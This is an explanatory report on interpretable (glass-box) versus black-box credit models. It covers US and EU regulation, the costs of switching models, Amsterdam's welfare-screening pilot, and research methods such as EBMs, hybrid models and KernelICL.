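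The OCC's supervisory framework covers an AI system's purpose, risks, controls, oversight, resilience and testing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may use to classify risk, along with the harm a decision could do and whether the bank can reverse it. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts, because the agent can start transactions. The agent could pose this greater risk even if its rules were perfectly readable.

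Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standards. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's framework does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. It also argues that the framework omits the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

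Regulation B already requires lenders to give applicants reasons for refusing credit, and according to Morrison Foerster's summary, using AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties. An independent audit would still help, because applicants can't check whether the reasons are accurate. The criticism about boards is partly right. The framework mentions them, but only to list steps they "may" take, such as naming the executives accountable for AI.

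### Instructions for the organisation using a model

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where deployers are the organisations that use it. The developer must give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and any features that help to explain its output.

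Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The overseers also need to be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

A useful instruction for a loan officer might be "The model is wrong for 30% of applicants with less than two years of credit history, so review these yourself." Like the note about unusual apartments in the pricing experiments, this gives the officer a reason to doubt a particular score, which a list of attributions may not.

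These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the amendment had taken effect. It is less clear when Article 86 will matter in practice, because the article is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same high-risk category. The GDPR right in the Austrian case already applies.

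US bank regulators recognise that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods. They still consider it sound practice for a bank that buys a model to understand its design, data and performance, and to monitor its results.

### Should the law require a glass box?

None of these rules requires a glass-box model. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpretation tools, US bank regulators accept interpretability measures, and the Court of Justice suggested that explaining how different data would change the result could be enough. Regulation B comes closest to an indirect ban on black-box models. A lender that can't work out the principal reasons for its model's refusals can't send accurate notices, so it can't lawfully use that model to refuse people.

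Rudin proposes going further. One possible rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The main argument for such rules is that a readable model removes a source of error. A lender can take its reasons directly from a scorecard, while a lender that uses SHAP also has to choose suitable background data and handle related features correctly. Reviewers can also find and repair a fault like the asthma rule more easily. Rudin also argues that companies profit from black boxes but don't bear the consequences when a prediction about one person is wrong, so they have little reason to choose a readable model voluntarily.

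A strong argument against requiring glass-box models is that they may be less accurate, and some of the extra errors could be refusals of people who would have repaid. Rudin's stricter rule avoids this problem by applying only when a glass-box model performs as well as the black box, but then it would often not apply. A company that wanted to keep its black box would also have no reason to search hard for a good alternative.

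A regulator that required interpretable models would also have to define "interpretable", perhaps by setting a maximum number of terms. Otherwise, companies could comply with a 5,000-node tree. Language models have no glass-box substitute, so the same requirement would effectively ban them.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A lender can use a readable model without publishing it, and show it only to validators and supervisors. But competitors can more easily reconstruct a short model from refusal letters or test applications, so requiring readable models would reduce the value of some companies' work. The Court of Justice's solution, in which an authority sees the secret and decides what to pass on, works for either kind of model.

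People may also game a model they understand. Rudin argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since a good one would reward real improvement. This is often true in lending, where an applicant who pays down a credit card to raise a score may become a safer borrower, unlike one who only gets a higher credit limit. The argument is less convincing for fraud. If a bank reviews every transfer above $9,000 and thieves learn the rule, they will send $8,900, even if the rule worked well before. The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

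Rudin's reporting rule seems easier to justify. A lender can usually train an EBM on data it has already prepared, and comparing the two models would show a supervisor how much accuracy the black box adds. The April guidance already suggests benchmarking as a form of validation, but a bank doesn't have to do it.

### Why a readable model is not an accountable one

An organisation is accountable for a decision if someone there has to justify it to a person or body that can question the answer, order a correction and impose consequences. Interpretability helps with the justification, but it doesn't establish who has to give one, who can ask for it, or what happens if it is inadequate.

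Suppose a bank buys a glass-box scorecard from a vendor, and one row has the wrong sign, so that applicants lose points for a long credit history. Anyone who read the table would see the mistake. But it could remain for years, because the loan officers have no authority to change it, the vendor believes that checking it is the bank's job, the bank's validator left last year, and applicants see only "average months on file" in their letters.

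To prevent this, the bank needs a named owner with the power to stop the model, a validator who can force a change, and a record of which version made each decision. Applicants need a way to challenge a refusal and have someone reconsider it, and a supervisor or court must be able to act if the bank ignores them. All of this is possible with a black box too, although the bank's staff will find it harder to answer some questions.

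The law sometimes provides no remedy for a problem that everyone can see. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An EBM's curve could show that short rental histories lower people's scores, and a comparison of approvals could show that this mostly affects one ethnic group. Until July 2026, Regulation B supported claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than others without good reason. The CFPB has removed those provisions. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal and other laws may apply, but an applicant who can prove the effect from the bank's own curve now has a weaker claim under Regulation B.

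## How does a team replace a black-box model with a glass-box one?

None of the rules in the previous section requires a lender to give up its black box, so the choice mostly depends on how much the switch would cost and save. A careful team first estimates what each kind of error costs. It then trains a glass-box model on the same data, measures the difference in performance, studies the cases where the two models disagree, and fixes the features. Next, it runs the new model alongside the old one without using the new model's predictions to make decisions. After this trial, it switches to the new model but keeps the old one available in case it needs to switch back.

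### Pricing the errors

A hypothetical lender makes 100,000 loan decisions a year with a boosted model. Approving someone who defaults costs it $8,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it $1,000 in lost profit. The lender trains an EBM on the same records and finds that it gets 10.2% of decisions wrong, compared with 10.0% for the boosted model, or 200 more mistakes a year. If 50 of these are defaults and 150 are refusals of good borrowers, the extra mistakes cost $550,000 a year, an average of $2,750 each.

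The lender expects the EBM to save money elsewhere:

| Saving | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the reasons for refusals | 20,000 refusals × 12 minutes, at $50 an hour | $200,000 |
| Validation | 1,500 hours at $100 | $150,000 |
| Explanation software and computing | | $50,000 |
| Total | | $400,000 |

On these figures, switching would lose the lender $150,000 a year. The lender would break even at 145 extra mistakes, a gap of about 0.15 percentage points. The result depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. If all 200 extra mistakes were refusals of good borrowers, they would cost the lender only $200,000 and the switch would pay for itself, although this calculation leaves out the harm to those borrowers.

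### How certain is the gap?

Say the lender measured the gap on 20,000 past loans, and the two models disagreed on 600 of them. The boosted model was right on 320 of these and the EBM on 280. The difference of 40 loans out of 20,000 is the gap of 0.2 percentage points.

Loans on which the models agree don't affect the difference, so the uncertainty comes from the 600 on which they disagree. The standard error is roughly the square root of 600, or 24 loans, which gives a 95% range of 40 ± 48. Over 100,000 decisions, the EBM could make anywhere from 40 fewer mistakes to 440 more. That ranges from a saving of $110,000 to a cost of $1.2 million, before counting the other savings.

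The lender can't yet tell whether the switch is worthwhile. It would need four times as many test loans to halve the range. It may learn more, and sooner, by reading some of the 320 cases that only the EBM got wrong.

### Repairing the features

Those cases often have something in common. Boosted trees can approximate a ratio, such as debt divided by income, by making many cuts on the two columns, but an EBM can't do so without the right pair term. If the EBM's mistakes cluster among people whose debts are large for their incomes, the team can add the ratio as a column, which is also easier to read than a pair term's surface. If they cluster among people with missing values, the cause may be how the records code those values.

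The team then has to measure the gap again on loans it hasn't studied, because it chose the repairs to fix mistakes on the ones it has. If the repairs halve the gap to 100 extra mistakes, those mistakes cost $275,000 and the switch saves $125,000 a year.

### Running both models, then switching

In a silent run, the EBM scores every live application while the old model still makes the decisions. This can reveal problems that don't show up in past data, such as a column that arrives too late to use. But the old model still rejects the applicants whom only the EBM would approve, so the run can't show whether they would repay. The team could find out by approving a random 200 of them, but if 20% defaulted, it would lose $320,000 on the defaults and earn only $160,000 on the rest.

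The safest switch is gradual. The lender might use the EBM for a random 5% of applications, then a quarter, then nearly all. Random assignment lets the lender compare the two models' approvals and early missed payments fairly. The lender should also decide in advance which results would make it return to the old model, and keep that model and its inputs working until the first full outcomes arrive.

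Public accounts of companies replacing a live black box with a glass box seem to be scarce. Companies have little reason to publish them, so their scarcity is only weak evidence that such replacements are rare. In one well-documented live trial, in Amsterdam, an EBM replaced human screeners rather than a black box. The model used 15 features to choose welfare applications for investigation, and was analysed by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists.

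Amsterdam ran the EBM on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, and most of that difference disappeared.

In mid-2023, Amsterdam used the revised model to screen every incoming application. (Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot from June to August, while the city gives April to July in the Dutch algorithm register.) Now the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations but got more, and they were about as likely to find a problem as before. It shelved the model that November.

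The EBM's readable curves did not prevent the pilot's problems. The cut-off was part of the trouble, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff had flagged only about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports considers that easy to fix, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The city also had nothing to compare the pilot with, because the model had completely replaced screening by staff. If staff had kept screening a random tenth of applications, the city could have seen whether the problems came from a change in the applicants or from the model.

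### Using the black box to choose features

A team can use its black-box model to choose features for a glass-box one. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained XGBoost on loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, and ranked the features by their SHAP values. They then trained glass-box models on only the top few features, and suggested refining the list with correlation checks and expert opinion. They trained the models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. About 20% of borrowers defaulted.

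| Model | Features | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87 | 66.5% |
| XGBoost | 87 | 66.9% |
| EBM | 87 | 67.4% |
| XGBoost | 20 | 66.4% |
| EBM | 20 | 67.2% |

Using more than ten features did not substantially improve results, so a lender could drop 77 of the 87 columns and still match the full black box. A second glass-box model, a logistic regression that takes its inputs from tiny decision trees, did worse than both the EBM and XGBoost.

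These results are encouraging for lenders, but they come from one dataset, and Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune the full models extensively. A well-tuned XGBoost might have come out ahead. All the scores are low, which suggests noisy data, where simple models tend to do best. The black box was also hardly needed to rank the features, because the EBM's own ranking contains the same ten features as XGBoost's in a slightly different order, although XGBoost produced its ranking faster.

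Schwartz and colleagues also recommend being wary of pair terms. Adding nine of them improved F1 by at most 0.4%, and one seemed to show that high earners with small loans were riskier than low earners with large ones. The model's total could still be sensible, because a pair term only corrects the sum of the two single-feature curves, and those curves had the right direction. But if the terms add so little accuracy, leaving them out saves reviewers from having to work this out.

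### Using a foundation model to choose interactions

Where interactions matter, a foundation model may be better at finding them. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method for this called TabDistill. It gives the data to a foundation model, in most tests TabPFN v2. For each record, it hides different combinations of features and measures how the predictions change to find which features act together. It then counts how often each interaction appears across the records and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM, which learns the terms from the real outcomes rather than from the foundation model's predictions.

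Jia and colleagues ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of them versions of TabDistill, on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than ten features. When the EBM predicted a quantity and was allowed only one interaction, the main version of TabDistill had an average rank of 1.8, against 3.6 for FAST, the EBM's usual search. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.2 and 4.9. In classification, FAST was slightly ahead at ranking cases when the EBM had five or six interactions.

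TabDistill therefore helps most when a team wants very few interactions, which is also when the model is easiest to read. But average ranks don't show how much the error fell, and the search is slow on large datasets, so a lender with 100,000 loans can't assume the same benefit. The glass-box model can also inherit a spurious interaction from the foundation model.

Unlike FAST, the method can find interactions among three features. In data on used Fiat 500s, it found that the way prices varied with longitude and latitude differed between sport models and other models. A person needs a separate map for each type of car to read this interaction.

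### Imitating the black box

A team can also train a glass-box model to copy the black box's scores instead of predicting past outcomes. If this surrogate makes the decisions, Rudin's objection to imperfect copies no longer applies. The surrogate still copies the black box's faults, such as the asthma pattern, but it can learn from any number of applications, including those with no known outcome, because the black box can score them.

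*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes this route for controlling wind farms. An EBM first learns to imitate a control policy as accurately as possible. Experts then remove terms they can't justify or add others, and may accept some loss of accuracy.

In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) discuss an algorithm that finds the smallest single decision tree with the same predictions as an ensemble, but they note that methods that guarantee a match often produce trees with far more leaves than people can read.

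Some copies of black-box models are meant to run faster rather than to be interpretable. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduces a tool that turns its foundation model into a conventional neural network or a set of trees for one dataset. The copy is much faster and nearly as accurate, but it is still a black box.

A smaller change is to keep the boosted trees but constrain them. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe an XGBoost model of Lending Club loans with monotonic constraints on features such as income. Accuracy fell only in the second decimal place, but the model pulled scores towards the average, so high-risk applicants looked safer and low-risk ones riskier. The constraints guarantee the direction of certain features' effects, but the lender still can't read the whole model.

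### Passing on the hard cases

In a hybrid system, a glass-box model decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a black box. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) presents this as a way to choose any point between full transparency and none. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) measures transparency as the share of cases that the glass-box model decides.

Heile and colleagues use a short series of small decision trees. Each leaf either gives an answer or defers to the next tree, and the last tree can defer to XGBoost. Training minimises the number of mistakes plus a penalty for every split and every case that reaches the black box. This table compares accuracy on two datasets when at most a quarter of cases could reach XGBoost:

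| Dataset | One small tree | Hybrid | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

On the FICO loans, the gap is smaller than the error bars, so a lender would gain little from a hybrid and could use the single tree. On the California data, the hybrid closes a two-point gap. On the worst of the 17 datasets in the main comparison, it was still three points behind XGBoost. Sending about 40% of cases to the black box could bring the hybrid within two points of XGBoost on each of 25 datasets.

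For the lender with 100,000 decisions, a hybrid that sent a quarter of refusals to the black box would save at most $150,000 on checking reasons. It would save little on validation, because the lender would have to validate both models and the rule that chooses between them. But if the hybrid matched the boosted model's accuracy, it would be better than the first EBM, which lost $150,000 a year.

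A hybrid also gives only some people a readable decision. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measured how the share of people who get one differs between demographic groups, using four hybrid methods on three datasets. In several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, with almost everyone in one group getting a readable decision and almost everyone in another going to the black box. On the COMPAS data, one method generally gave African-American defendants readable decisions less often than other defendants. The gaps were largest when the cases were split fairly evenly between the black box and the readable model.

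Jabbar Zare and colleagues required the groups' shares to be within five percentage points of each other in the training data. This greatly reduced the differences on test data and barely changed accuracy. It didn't help with a second problem, which is that equally accurate hybrids can send the same person to different parts. An applicant could get a readable decision from one version and an opaque one from another, and the lender couldn't justify the difference.

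### KernelICL

A foundation model can't become a scorecard, but its last step can become readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, started from a foundation model called TabICL. It turns each applicant into a list of 512 numbers, and a small neural network turns that list into a prediction. Their version, KernelICL, replaces the small network with a weighted average of past outcomes:

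predicted risk = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = Kᵢ / Σ Kⱼ and Kᵢ = exp(−γ dᵢ²)

Here yᵢ is 1 if past applicant i defaulted and 0 if not, dᵢ is the distance between that applicant's list and the new applicant's, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If only three past applicants are close enough to matter, with K values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 45%, 30% and 25%. If the first and third defaulted, the predicted risk is 70%.

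On 55 yes-or-no datasets, KernelICL was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for TabICL's usual average of several runs, a difference that could be chance. But a reviewer would often have too many past cases to read, because KernelICL's weights were as spread out, on average, as an equal split among 29% of the training data. For a lender with 10,000 past loans, that is about 2,900 loans. A version that uses only the five nearest cases is easy to check, but its accuracy was 81.3%.

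A reviewer can see that the model treated two applicants as similar, but can't tell from the distances why. In a test on diabetes data, the five cases the model placed nearest to the patient were much closer in blood glucose and body mass index than those an ordinary nearest-neighbour method picked, which makes medical sense. This is reassuring, but it is a check made afterwards, like any post-hoc explanation.

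The weights also don't capture all of the past cases' influence. The network processes all the training records and their outcomes before it produces any list, so a past applicant with zero weight can still affect the distances between other people.

Looking inside the network has helped only a little so far. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) had TabPFN v2 compute a × b + c and used a probe to recover a × b from its middle layers. But when they ran the model on many separate datasets and pooled the activations, a probe for the coefficients of a simple formula did poorly. A probe that works on one lender's table may therefore fail on another's.

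KernelICL wouldn't settle the question of refusal letters either. A lender that wrote "You resemble these five people who defaulted" wouldn't be naming a factor, and it couldn't show the applicant those people's files. KernelICL also requires access to the model's internal layers, because it replaces the last one. Prior Labs offers TabPFN-3.5 to businesses through a managed service, and a customer who receives only predictions can't make that change.

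### What gets in the way

Some features are themselves the output of black boxes, like the external risk estimate in the scorecard. The FICO credit score, whose formula is proprietary, ranked first or second in all three of Schwartz and colleagues' full models. A team can train the EBM with and without such a column to see how much it improves the model. If the improvement is small, the team can replace the column with the underlying records, such as missed payments. If the team keeps the column, it needs to know when the formula changes, because the EBM's curve was fitted to the old version.

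Other software may depend on the old scores. For example, a pricing system might charge more to everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. If the new model's scores bunch towards the average, as the constrained XGBoost's did, far fewer people will score above 30%, even if the ranking hasn't changed. The team has to reset such thresholds before the switch.

Staff time is another obstacle. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which applies EBMs to satellite images of storms, warns that a readable model needs custom work up front for each application. A black box avoids that work, but its owners often spend more time later trying to explain it, with limited success. A lender whose data columns already have clear meanings should need less preparation than a team that has to extract features from images. Still, if the changeover took $300,000 of staff time, the lender that saves $125,000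 a year would need almost two and a half years to recover it. Its reviewers would also need practice reading curves, because the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed many faults.

Outsiders can copy a simple model. Suppose a lender's scorecard has 16 characteristics with five rows each, and its online form returns exact scores. A competitor could work out every row's points relative to a starting applicant with 65 test applications, one for the starting applicant and one for each of the 64 rows that applicant doesn't fall in. The lender can make copying harder by giving the decision and its reasons without the score, and by limiting repeat applications. It can make the model harder to game by relying on features it can check against independent records.

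SAFE's *Policy Letter 114*, from a financial research institute in Frankfurt, argues that lenders facing unpredictable disclosure duties may simplify their models and narrow their lending criteria so that explanations reveal less. A model simplified for that reason could misprice loans or shut out borrowers with unusual histories. To guard against this, a team can compare the old and new models' approvals of such borrowers during the silent run.
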